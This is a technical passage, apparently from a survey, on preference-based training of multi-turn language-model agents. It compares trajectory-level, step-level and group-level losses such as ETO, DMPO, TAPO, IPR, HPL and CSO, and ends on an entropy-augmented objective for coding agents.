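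In one WebShop test task, the agent must buy a hair treatment in the "3pc" option for less than 40 dollars. The cloned agent found a suitable product but bought it without selecting the option, and earned a reward of 0.5. After ETO training, the agent clicked "3pcs" before buying, and earned 1.

The table shows average rewards for Llama-2-7B-Chat on a scale of 0 to 100. "Unseen" tasks involve variations absent from training, such as boiling lead instead of water. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains the agent to imitate both the expert data and its own successful attempts.

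| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| RFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO scored highest in every column and also improved two other language models on WebShop and ScienceWorld. The individual gains are less certain than this consistency suggests, because the test sets are small. On ALFWorld, ETO solved 12 more of the 140 seen tasks and 7 more of the 134 unseen ones. The largest gain, 12 points on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, came partly from completing more subgoals, since the share of tasks completed rose only from 73.5 to 78.2 per cent.

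The WebShop and ScienceWorld agents improved for two rounds and later declined. The ALFWorld agent improved only in the first round, and after the second it was worse than the cloned agent. Song and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting, since every round used the same tasks and expert trajectories. The mathematics model improved over three rounds, with new problems in each round and up to 30 attempts at each problem.

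ETO was also tested on WebShop without any expert. The untrained model attempted each task several times, and the better attempts became the preferred examples in the training pairs. Training on these pairs lowered its average reward from 17.9 to 12.5. Imitating its own best attempts instead raised the reward to 48.4, and applying ETO after that raised it to 51.2. The better of two poor attempts may still be a poor example, and DPO can reduce its loss by making both less likely. As in the mathematics experiments, imitation seems to be needed first, until the model has learned the format of the task.

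An expert trajectory avoids the exploration limit that held back the game agents, because the agent need not find a success by itself. But it makes credit assignment harder. Even if the agent acted sensibly at first, its thoughts will rarely match the expert's word for word, so the terms for the opening steps do not cancel in the loss. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats the agent as having gone wrong from the start. When they compared single steps instead, the results were no better than cloning, although later work on tool-using agents succeeded with single-step comparisons.

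### Why the length of an attempt matters

Expert trajectories in ScienceWorld average about 14 turns, while a failing agent may repeat a useless command until it runs out of steps. Trajectory-level DPO sums log-ratios over the actions in each trajectory, so the longer trajectory in a pair contributes more terms to the loss. If the expert took 5 actions and the failed attempt took 40, raising the log-probability of every expert action by 0.01 widens the gap between the two sums by 0.05. Lowering the log-probability of every failed action by the same amount widens it by 0.40. Training can therefore reduce the loss mostly by suppressing repetition, which teaches the agent little about what to do instead.

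Shi and colleagues measured this effect by dividing failed ScienceWorld attempts into three groups by length and training on the same number of pairs from each. The longer the failed attempts were, the worse the DPO agent performed.

They also object on theoretical grounds, arguing that the constant Z in DPO's single-step solution depends on the current state and so cannot cancel when two trajectories pass through different states. This is too strong. The derivation for the mathematics model showed that the intermediate soft values cancel in a deterministic environment, whatever the length of the trajectory. WebShop is deterministic by design, so the sum is valid there, and the imbalance between long and short trajectories is a practical problem.

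### Deriving the DMPO loss

Shi and colleagues' alternative, DMPO, starts from the occupancy measure. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the share of an agent's time that it spends taking action a after history h is

$$d^\pi(h,a) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, P(h_t = h,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

where the fraction in front makes the shares add up to one. The usual objective penalises changes in the policy's action probabilities. DMPO's objective penalises changes in the occupancy measure:

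$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim d^\pi}\big(r(h,a)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(d^\pi \,\|\, d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big)$$

If $d^\pi$ could be any distribution, this would be the same problem that DPO solves for single answers, and the solution for the reward would have the same form:

$$r(h,a) = \beta \log \frac{d^{\pi^*}(h,a)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(h,a)} + \beta \log Z$$

Z is now a single constant, because it normalises one distribution over all histories and actions. It still does not cancel when trajectories differ in length. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the coefficient of $\beta \log Z$ in the discounted sum of rewards is 4.1 for a trajectory of five steps and 6.5 for one of ten. Shi and colleagues therefore multiply each sum by $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^T)$, which turns it into a weighted average. The coefficient is then 1 for both trajectories, so the $\beta \log Z$ terms cancel.

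The remaining ratio of occupancy measures looks impossible to compute. In most environments, many paths lead to the same state, and adding them up requires the environment's transition probabilities. A text agent's state, however, is its whole history, and only one path leads to it. The environment's factors then cancel as they do in trajectory-level DPO, and the ratio for step t is the product of the policy's probability ratios for all actions up to and including that step. Collecting the terms that belong to each action gives

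$$L_{\mathrm{DMPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1} \phi(t,T_w) \log \frac{\pi(a_t^w \mid h_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w \mid h_t^w)} - \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1} \phi(t,T_l) \log \frac{\pi(a_t^l \mid h_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l \mid h_t^l)}\right)$$

$$\phi(t,T) = \gamma^t\, \frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}$$

This is trajectory-level DPO with a weight on each action. The weight is the share of the trajectory, discounted by $\gamma$ per step, that lies at or after that action, so the first action always has a weight of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and five steps, the weights are 1.00, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights approach a straight-line decline from 1.0 to 0.2 rather than becoming equal. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the weights on all actions after the first approach 0.

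### Does the argument hold?

Shi and colleagues prefer the occupancy constraint because it should reduce compounding errors. In imitation learning, matching an expert's occupancy measure encourages an agent that has strayed to return to states the expert visited. But the ratio is computable because each state includes the full history, and this removes the benefit. A shopper who opens the wrong product can click back to the results, but the history now includes the detour, so no expert trajectory without that detour contains the same state. For trajectories of equal length, the occupancy penalty equals the ordinary KL penalty on each action multiplied by the weights $\phi(t,T)$, so the new constraint differs from the old one only in its emphasis on early steps.

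The solution for $d^{\pi^*}$ may also be a distribution that no agent can achieve. Suppose a task has two steps, with no discounting and $\beta = 1$. The reference policy always takes the same first action and then succeeds half the time, for a reward of 1. It spends half its time on the first step, a quarter on a successful second step and a quarter on a failed one. Multiplying each share by $e^{r}$ and rescaling gives 0.35, 0.48 and 0.17, so the ideal agent would spend 65 per cent of its time on second steps. This is impossible because every attempt has one first step and one second step. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may be unreachable for this reason, and call DMPO a good approximation. They add that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in general.

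The normalisation also means that the judge in the Bradley-Terry model compares average rewards instead of totals. If the only reward is 1 at the end of a success and discounting is negligible, a success after 5 steps scores 0.2 and one after 20 steps scores 0.05, so the slower success is barely preferable to a failure. The weights may still be useful, but experiments would have to show it.

### Clean and noisy failures

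Shi and colleagues used expert trajectories as the preferred examples and compared two kinds of rejected trajectory. The noisy ones contained repeated actions or meaningless words. They removed these for the clean setting and kept the more sensible failures.

On noisy data, they compared DMPO with DPO directly, averaging over three training runs.

| Model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
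|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 64.1 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 47.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, DMPO | 66.6 | 61.9 | 58.4 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 63.7 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 74.5 | 88.3 |
| Mistral-7B, DMPO | 64.3 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 74.2 | 88.8 |

DMPO scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, but its average lead over all ten was only 0.6 points. It also has an extra setting to tune, $\gamma$. Small values of $\gamma$ worked best on noisy data and larger ones on clean data, which fits the explanation that the late steps of a noisy failure are mostly repetition. DMPO's performance held up as the failed attempts grew longer.

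On clean data with Llama-2-7B, DMPO scored 70.1 on WebShop and 72.4 and 61.7 on seen and unseen ScienceWorld tasks. In Shi and colleagues' rerun, ETO scored 69.8, 68.5 and 61.1. The only large difference is on seen ScienceWorld tasks. Song and colleagues had reported ScienceWorld scores of 73.8 and 65.0 for ETO, both higher than DMPO's. The two groups' cloned agents also scored differently on seen tasks, at 67.4 and 56.8, so scores from the two works are not comparable.

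Removing noisy failures helped more than changing the loss. DMPO gained 3.5 points on WebShop and 10.5 and 3.3 points on ScienceWorld when trained on clean pairs instead of noisy ones.

### Averages, trimmed pairs and a common scale

A simpler way to handle length is to replace the sum with an average. *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) does this for web agents, using the mean log-probability per turn. The student, a 3-billion-parameter language model, attempts a stream of browser tasks. When it fails, GPT-4o may attempt the same task, and if GPT-4o succeeds, the two trajectories form a pair.

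They also trim the pairs to three or four turns per side. They keep the teacher's turns that the student finds least likely, because it can learn the most from them, and the student's own turns that it finds most likely, because it would probably repeat them. In one task, the student had to enter a word using a page's autocomplete menu. The trimmed teacher trajectory kept the turns that opened the menu and edited the suggestion, but dropped the final click on "submit", which the student could already do.

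With DPO, trimming reduced training computation by 41 per cent on MiniWoB, a set of short browser tasks, and the student's successes rose from 38.0 to 40.5 out of 125. On the longer tasks of TimeWarp, computation fell by 65 per cent and successes fell from 39.5 to 39.0 out of 150. Imitating the teacher's successful trajectories produced only 29 successes on MiniWoB and 17 on TimeWarp, about as many as the student had with no training. Trimming thus saved computation with little or no loss of successes, although it departs from the theory, since the soft values cancel only when no step is missing.

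Averaging the log-ratios over tokens shrinks the scores, so the same $\beta$ has a weaker effect. Sun, Yang and colleagues corrected for this in *TriPhysBench* (November 2026), where they trained a model to answer physics questions about videos with the help of web search and Python. They divided each trajectory's summed log-ratio by its number of tokens, then multiplied by the average number of tokens over all pairs. Most of their pairs came from the model's own attempts. When no new attempt was good enough, they substituted a verified trajectory from the supervised stage.

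The rules give very different weights to the same actions. The table assumes turns of equal length and an average trajectory of 10 steps.

| Rule | Weight of each action, 5 steps | Weight of each action, 20 steps | Total, 5 steps | Total, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| DMPO, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1.00 falling to 0.16 | 1.00 falling to 0.02 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Mean per turn | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
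| Average-length scaling | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |

DMPO reduces the advantage of long trajectories but does not remove it. The two averaging rules give both trajectories the same total, and scaling by the average length keeps it close to the total in ordinary DPO.

Sun and colleagues found that preference training raised answer accuracy from 51.0 to 54.2 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 53.4 to 54.6 for a 9-billion-parameter model and from 49.4 to 58.2 for a 27-billion-parameter model. The test had 110 questions, so the standard error is nearly 5 points. Sun and colleagues did not compare their length-scaled loss with an unscaled one, so the results support preference training in general but not their length correction.

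### Groups instead of pairs

Pairing is not the only way to learn from failures. Zhou, Li and Zeng (2026), in *Token-level Advantage Policy Optimization from Negative Feedback in Multi-Turn Agents*, sample a group of attempts at each task and compare each attempt with the group's average. Their method, TAPO, gives a full success a reward of 1 and anything else 0, and computes an advantage for attempt i:

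$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. It stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.1 times its value under the reference policy, and stops lowering it once it falls to 0.8 times that value. TAPO also skips the tokens that the model was almost certain to write, which are roughly half of the total, and adds a small imitation loss on successful attempts.

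Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-4B, a newer model with 4 billion parameters. NSR is a simpler method that gives every success +1 and every failure −1 instead of using pairs.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.7 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 72.8 | 74.2 |
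| DPO on pairs | 74.3 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 81.3 | 80.2 |
| RFT | 82.1 | 84.7 | 79.2 | 92.2 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| NSR | 78.4 | 87.9 | 80.7 | 91.2 | 89.8 | 85.6 |
| TAPO | 81.9 | 90.2 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 94.6 | 89.4 |

TAPO beat DPO by an average of 9.2 points. RFT, which discards failed attempts, also beat DPO everywhere, although Song and colleagues had found RFT weaker than ETO. A stronger base model produces more successful attempts to imitate, which may explain part of the reversal.

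Group comparison explains only part of TAPO's lead over DPO. Averaged over WebShop and the two unseen test sets, DPO scored 77.7 and TAPO 87.0. Without its token filter, TAPO averaged 83.6, close to the 83.0 of NSR, which uses fixed rewards and penalties, so scoring each attempt relative to its group added little. With only the imitation loss, TAPO averaged 81.7 but scored slightly higher on WebShop than the full method did. Training on failures therefore helped on the laboratory and household tasks but not on WebShop.

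Pairing can use unequal numbers of successes and failures. For example, two successes and six failures can form twelve different pairs. This weakens Zhou and colleagues' argument that pairing wastes data because attempts rarely come in matched numbers of successes and failures. Pairs cannot use groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, but TAPO gains little from these groups either. It discards groups without a success, and in a group without a failure every advantage is zero, leaving only the imitation loss.

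The headline average of 87.0 also combines scores from different amounts of training, three epochs for WebShop and ScienceWorld and five for ALFWorld. When all three were scored after the same number of epochs, the best average was 86.0, and it had dropped to 82.1 after six epochs.

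## Tool-using agents compared at single steps instead of whole attempts

ETO, DMPO and TAPO all learn from the result of a whole attempt. When an agent calls tools, such as a database or a search engine, one bad call can spoil an attempt in which every other call was sensible. Several newer methods therefore compare single actions, or short runs of actions, that start from the same situation.

### The same push for every action

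The derivative of the trajectory-level DPO loss shows how strongly training pushes on each action. If p is the modelled probability that the preferred trajectory wins, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \log \pi(a_t^w \mid h_t^w)} = -\beta(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \log \pi(a_t^l \mid h_t^l)} = +\beta(1-p)$$

Training moves against the derivative, so it pushes up the log-probability of every preferred action and pushes down that of every rejected one. Every push is the same size, because neither expression depends on t or on what the action achieved. With $\beta = 0.1$ and p = 0.5 at the start of training, that size is 0.05. DMPO makes the size depend on the action's position, but not on whether the action was good.

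*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two trained agents use a database to answer the question "What is the money rank of the tallest poker player?" One table lists players and their money ranks, and another lists people and their heights.

| Step | Failed attempt | Successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the tables | Lists the tables |
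| 2 | Looks up the columns of the player table | Looks up the columns of the player table |
| 3 | Joins the tables on the wrong column and sorts the shortest player first | Sorts by a height column that the player table lacks, and gets an error |
| 4 | Submits the wrong result | Looks up the columns of the people table |
| 5 | | Runs a correct query |
| 6 | | Submits the result |

Suppose these attempts form a preference pair. The first step is identical in both, so its terms cancel. Both attempts use the same command at step 2, but the thoughts before it differ, so training makes the failed attempt's reasoning less likely even though it is sound. Training also reinforces the successful attempt's faulty query at step 3 as strongly as its correct query at step 5.

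These errors can average out over many pairs if the agent wrote both attempts, but they may not with ETO's expert trajectories, because the agent's own wording of a sound step appears mainly in rejected attempts.

In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a web-research agent with ETO for several rounds. The agent improved at first, but by the third round it performed worse than the supervised model. They argue that ETO had penalised every step of the failed attempts until the agent unlearned correct behaviour. Song and colleagues had attributed similar declines to overfitting, and the new result comes from only 39 test questions, so it doesn't settle the cause.

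### Scoring a step by continuing from it

Iterative step-level process refinement (IPR), a method from 2024, starts from an expert trajectory. At each step t, the cloned agent receives the expert's history up to that point, chooses its own action and continues to the end of the task. The expert's remaining steps form the preferred side of a pair and the agent's form the rejected side. Both sides share the earlier history, so the loss covers only what follows:

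$$L_{\mathrm{step}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{k \ge t} \log \frac{\pi(a_k^w \mid h_k^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_k^w \mid h_k^w)} - \beta \sum_{k \ge t} \log \frac{\pi(a_k^l \mid h_k^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_k^l \mid h_k^l)}\right)$$

This is less local than the name suggests. It doesn't penalize the steps before the fork, but it still lowers the probability of every step the agent took afterwards, including sound ones.

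IPR scores a step by running the agent several times from the state the step led to and averaging the final rewards. The environment must therefore be able to return to that state, which is possible in a simulated household but usually not on a live website or in an email account.

A few continuations give only a rough score. Suppose the agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time after a good step and 40 per cent after a worse one. With five continuations from each, the worse step scores higher 17 per cent of the time, and the two tie 20 per cent of the time. More continuations reduce the noise but take more computation.

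Gao and colleagues compared IPR with ETO on ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCode-SQL, the database environment in the example above. IPR's average score was 0.1 points higher with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.4 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter one. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Yet IPR needed about 750,000 model calls to build the ALFWorld data for the smaller model, 25 times as many as the roughly 30,000 ETO needed.

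### Comparing groups of actions

Many actions are useful only in combination with others. For example, getting an apple from a fridge means going to the fridge, opening it and taking the apple. Hierarchical preference learning (HPL), a method from Gao and colleagues, therefore adds a level between the single step and the whole attempt.

GPT-4o divides each expert trajectory into groups of actions that serve one subgoal, such as finding an object or operating an appliance. For each group, the cloned agent then starts from the same history and generates an alternative group with the same number of steps. Equal lengths avoid the imbalance that long failed trajectories cause in trajectory-level DPO.

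To score a group, the agent tries to finish the task five times from the state the group led to. In a simplified example with three attempts, the agent has just washed an apple that belongs in the fridge. It succeeds twice and fails once because it doesn't open the fridge, so the group scores 0.67.

These scores and the group lengths determine the order of training, called a curriculum. Training begins with short groups in which the expert's version scores much higher than the agent's. It then adds somewhat longer groups and pairs with somewhat closer scores, and finally all the rest. The full loss is the sum of the losses for imitation of the expert, trajectory-level DPO, IPR-style step comparisons and DPO on the groups.

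The table shows averages over the three environments. The last column counts the model calls used to build the ALFWorld data for the smaller model. HPL's count includes only the group pairs, and its trajectory and step pairs required more calls.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.0 | 60.9 | 0 |
| ETO | 55.4 | 63.5 | 30,000 |
| IPR | 55.5 | 63.8 | 750,000 |
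| HPL, groups of three steps | 56.7 | 66.3 | 213,000 |
| HPL, groups chosen by GPT-4o | 59.4 | 67.3 | 221,000 |

Most of the gain came from ALFWorld, where the larger model's success rate on unseen tasks rose from 78.1 per cent with IPR to 84.1 per cent. On WebShop, the same model's average reward rose by only one point. Fixed groups of three steps produced most of the larger model's gain, so the groups need not match subgoals exactly.

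Two ablations help separate the effect of the groups from those of the other losses and the curriculum. When Gao and colleagues removed one preference loss at a time from the 7B model, scores on every benchmark fell most without the group loss. When they kept all the losses but removed the curriculum, the average fell from 67.8 to 65.3. The curriculum therefore accounts for almost two thirds of the larger model's lead over IPR and about a third of the smaller model's. Much of HPL's advantage comes from the order of the data rather than the size of the units compared.

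Gao and colleagues also offer a proof that group comparisons greatly reduce the variance of the loss and add only a small bias, but its conditions don't fit these tasks. With their $\beta$ of 0.3, a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed bias of 0.1, the formula requires groups of 39 steps, while an ALFWorld attempt has at most 30. A discount factor closer to 1, which they consider realistic here, requires even longer groups.

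### Finding a step that changes the result

In critical step optimization (CSO), Li and colleagues start from the agent's failures instead of the expert's successes. They look for a point in a failed attempt where a different action would have led to success.

At each step of a failed attempt, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions. The same model acts as a process reward model, which scores single steps, and rates the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65. The agent then resumes from the high-scoring alternative and finishes the task by itself. If the final answer is correct, the alternative and the original action become a preference pair. The loss includes only these two actions.

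Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web, reads files and runs code. They tested it on 103 text-only questions from GAIA, which require several steps of research, and on 100 harder search tasks from XBench-DeepSearch. In the table, step-wise DPO uses the same process reward model as CSO but labels every step and doesn't check whether an alternative leads to success.

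| Method | GAIA, % correct | XBench-DeepSearch, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.9 | 23.0 |
| ETO | 38.9 | 22.0 |
| Step-wise DPO | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| IPR | 44.6 | 24.0 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 29.0 |

Step-wise DPO and ETO scored the same on GAIA, so comparing smaller units did not help when the labels came from an unchecked judge. An ablation of CSO also suggests that checking matters. Without the check, CSO produced 4,126 pairs and scored 43.6 per cent on GAIA, compared with 671 pairs and 49.5 per cent with it. Skipping the process reward model and checking every alternative gave 1,967 pairs and 48.5 per cent, so the reward model mainly reduces the amount of checking. CSO's lead over IPR on GAIA is five questions, so the ranking of those two methods is uncertain.

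The score also depended on which model produced each action. Pairing the stronger model's successful action with the agent's failed one gave the score of 49.5 per cent, while taking both actions from the agent gave 42.7 per cent.

CSO requires the agent to resume from any intermediate state, and Li and colleagues had to extend their software to allow this. The check can also favour an action that succeeded only by luck. Suppose the agent would succeed one time in five from a certain point, whichever action it took there. If all five alternatives pass the first filter, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will succeed, and CSO will then label the original action as the mistake. Retrying the original action would expose many of these cases, but CSO doesn't do this.

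Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) remove this source of luck in *Davinci-Tool* by making the continuations deterministic. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model in simulated tool environments that can restore any earlier state exactly. The model first makes one attempt, always choosing the most likely next token. The software then returns to as many as ten decisions in that attempt and samples two alternatives at each. After each alternative, the model again chooses the most likely token until the task ends, and a program checks whether it met all the requirements.

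If one action at a decision point leads to success and another to failure, the two form a preference pair. The loss covers only the turn where the attempts diverge, although that turn's label comes from the final result. One task needs at most 21 complete attempts, the original plus two for each of ten decisions. The method also avoids most of the length problem, because preferred and rejected turns average 68 and 70 tokens. However, each label depends on a single continuation, so a sound action counts as a mistake if the model's most likely next move is wrong.

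Yuan and colleagues first applied supervised fine-tuning to 30,395 checked trajectories, then trained on 1,150 preference pairs. The second stage raised the average score on $\tau^2$-bench, where the agent handles customer requests, from 85.1 to 88.2. It also raised the score on MCP-Atlas, which uses real tool servers, from 52.8 to 56.2, or three more successes in 89 tasks. On the multi-turn part of the BFCL function-calling test, the score rose from 60.6 to 62.8, with a gain of 8 points on requests with missing details and a loss of 1.5 on tasks that lack a needed function. The main results compare the final model with its supervised version and include no run trained on whole-attempt pairs, so they support preference training but do not show whether comparing single turns works better than comparing whole attempts.

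### The expert's action and the model's own mistake

In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) sample four actions from the current model at each state in an expert trajectory, without executing them or generating continuations. They discard actions that they cannot parse or that match the expert's tool and arguments. They then pair the expert's action, as preferred, with the most probable remaining action, as rejected. This trains the model to avoid its most likely mistake in that state. After some training, they sample new mistakes from the updated model.

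For a state s with expert action $a^+$ and model action $a^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta' \log \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta' \log \frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right) - \lambda \log \pi(a^+ \mid s)$$

$$\beta' = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\max(|a^+|, |a^-|)}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an action. Dividing by the square root of the length keeps long actions from dominating. The last term of the loss is ordinary imitation, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.5.

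The same tool call can be written in several formats, and the loss could favour a format instead of a decision. Chen and Yuille therefore write each pair in several formats and sometimes rename the tools. They also insert a wrong call and its result into some histories to train the model to choose the right action after an error.

The evaluation used StableToolBench, a set of tool-calling tasks; the shop-assistant tasks of $\tau$-bench; and Mind2Web, where a model chooses actions on recorded web pages. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that compares fresh attempts within a group. The table shows the results for a 9-billion-parameter model.

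| Method | StableToolBench | $\tau$-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.5 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| Supervised, with varied formats | 92.2 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| ETO | 92.5 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 88.6 | 40.0 | – |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

On StableToolBench, varied formats account for nearly all of the improvement over plain supervised fine-tuning. The preference pairs matter much more on the other two benchmarks. ETO's result on $\tau$-bench is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs, but Agentic-DPO also beat ETO there with both smaller models. Agentic-DPO performed about as well as GRPO, and its training steps were much faster. Each took 1.6 times as long as a step of supervised fine-tuning, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO, which needs new attempts throughout training.

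Training still depended on imitation. For a 2-billion-parameter model on StableToolBench, removing the imitation term reduced accuracy from 90.9 to 72.5 per cent. Removing the initial stage of supervised fine-tuning reduced it to zero, because the model stopped producing valid tool calls.

The pairs are easy to build because nobody checks what the model's action would have led to, so any action that differs from the expert's counts as a mistake. In the poker example, looking up the people table first is just as sensible as looking up the player table first, but one of them would become the rejected action. Chen and Yuille also acknowledge that their pairs cover only states in the expert's trajectories. The inserted errors imitate some of the situations the model's own mistakes would create, while CSO and Davinci-Tool collect such situations directly.

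### Single steps with whole-attempt labels

A loss can compare single steps even when its labels come from whole attempts. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay, 2026) tried this for decisions on whether health insurance should cover a procedure. The agent, a small network rather than a language model, retrieves passages from the coverage rules one at a time and chooses when to stop. A program then makes the coverage decision from those passages alone. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and -1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each passage retrieved.

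Sharifullin and colleagues first tried trajectory-level DPO on recorded attempts of three to eight steps. They report that it could not extrapolate beyond those lengths, although the test allowed 20 steps. They then paired actions by position, matching the first action of a higher-scoring attempt with the first action of a lower-scoring one and so on, and gave each pair its own DPO loss. This version reached 92 per cent accuracy in an average of 10.6 steps. Behaviour cloning was equally accurate but always used all 20 steps.

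The study is weak evidence about credit assignment. Sharifullin and colleagues give no scores for the trajectory-level version, and the step-level version still rejects a sound action if it comes from a lower-scoring attempt. After the first step, the paired actions usually come from different states, so the constants that cancel in the derivation of DPO may not cancel here. The step-level version differs in giving each step its own sigmoid, so one step's loss no longer depends on how well the model already separates the paired actions at other steps.

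*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* matches each step of the better attempt with the most similar step of the worse one, based on the action, the tool and the agent's memory, and keeps the matches in order. It ranks attempts mainly by correctness, with small deductions for extra tool calls and turns. Matching similar steps makes the comparisons fairer, but each step is still labelled better or worse according to the attempt it came from.

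### The case for whole-trajectory labels

A whole-trajectory label usually takes the least work to obtain, because it requires only one result per attempt and doesn't require restoring earlier states. This advantage depends on already having good attempts for the preferred side. Li and colleagues had the stronger model produce them for ETO, and by their count the data then took 50 per cent more tokens than step-wise DPO, while CSO took 19 per cent more.

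The label for a whole attempt is also less noisy. A program can check whether a completed attempt succeeded, whereas the value of a single step has to be estimated from a few continuations or a judge's opinion.

The strongest argument for longer comparisons is that some effects take several actions to appear. Suppose an expert's plan needs two unusual actions in a row, and the agent would follow the first with the second only 5 per cent of the time. Five continuations from the first action would all fail 77 per cent of the time, so the action would look useless when the agent was just unable to finish the plan. Training that prefers the expert's whole trajectory raises the probability of both actions together. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* uses the final result as its reward because an action's effect may appear only several steps later.

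No unit of comparison worked best in every experiment. Song and colleagues' step comparisons did no better than cloning. Comparing whole trajectories worked better than comparing single steps in an experiment with robot arms, though other robot work compares stages of a task. HPL trains with step, group and trajectory losses together, and removing only the trajectory loss made the agent worse.

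## Coding agents labelled by whether the tests pass

Software often comes with unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and check the result. Researchers can use these tests to label an agent's whole attempt at a repair as a success or failure. In *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used such labels to train agents that fix bugs in real code repositories. Their method, EntroPO, adds a reward for variety to the multi-turn losses derived for the mathematics model. Variety matters because a coding agent can make many attempts at the same bug and submit only the best one.

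### From a bug report to a labelled attempt

An attempt starts with the text of an issue, which describes a bug or a missing feature, and a copy of the repository in an isolated environment. In each turn, the agent writes reasoning and one tool call, which can view or edit a file, search the code, run a shell command or end the attempt. The environment returns text, such as file contents or an error message. As with the mathematics model, the history is the whole exchange so far, and the loss covers only the agent's text.

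The agents first learned to imitate successful attempts by GLM-4.5, a larger language model. The fine-tuned agents and GLM-4.5 then attempted problems from R2E-Gym, where each problem has its own tests. Each attempt ended in a patch, the set of changes made to the code. Each preference pair contained two attempts at the same problem, with the one whose patch passed the tests preferred over the one whose patch failed. When an agent never solved a problem, a successful attempt by GLM-4.5 could serve as the preferred one.

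To save memory, Yu and colleagues limited training sequences to 18,000 tokens. In use, the agent could take 200 turns and 131,072 tokens, about seven times the training limit. If the software truncated longer attempts, the loss excluded their last edits, which may have determined the pass or fail label. If it instead discarded those attempts, the agent learned only from short ones.

### How preference training reduces variety

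Suppose two agents each succeed on 30 per cent of their first attempts. One has a 30 per cent chance on every problem, so 16 independent attempts at a problem give it a 99.7 per cent chance of solving it at least once. The other always solves the same 30 per cent of problems and always fails the rest, so more attempts do not raise its success rate.

In theory, DPO does not reduce variety among correct solutions. Its ideal policy multiplies the probability of every correct attempt by the same factor, so two correct fixes keep their relative odds. DPO also does not restore variety that earlier training removed. In practice, the policy can narrow further, because a common fix appears in more of the preferred attempts and gets more updates. This would fit the mathematics results, where preference training no longer helped beyond 16 tries.

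### An objective that rewards variety

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different attempts:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau) \log P_\pi(\tau)$$

EntroPO adds it to the usual objective with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big(r(\tau)\big) - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) + \lambda H(\pi)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight of the KL penalty, previously called $\beta$, and not a discount factor. Writing out the penalty and the entropy, and setting $\zeta = \gamma + \lambda$, turns the objective into

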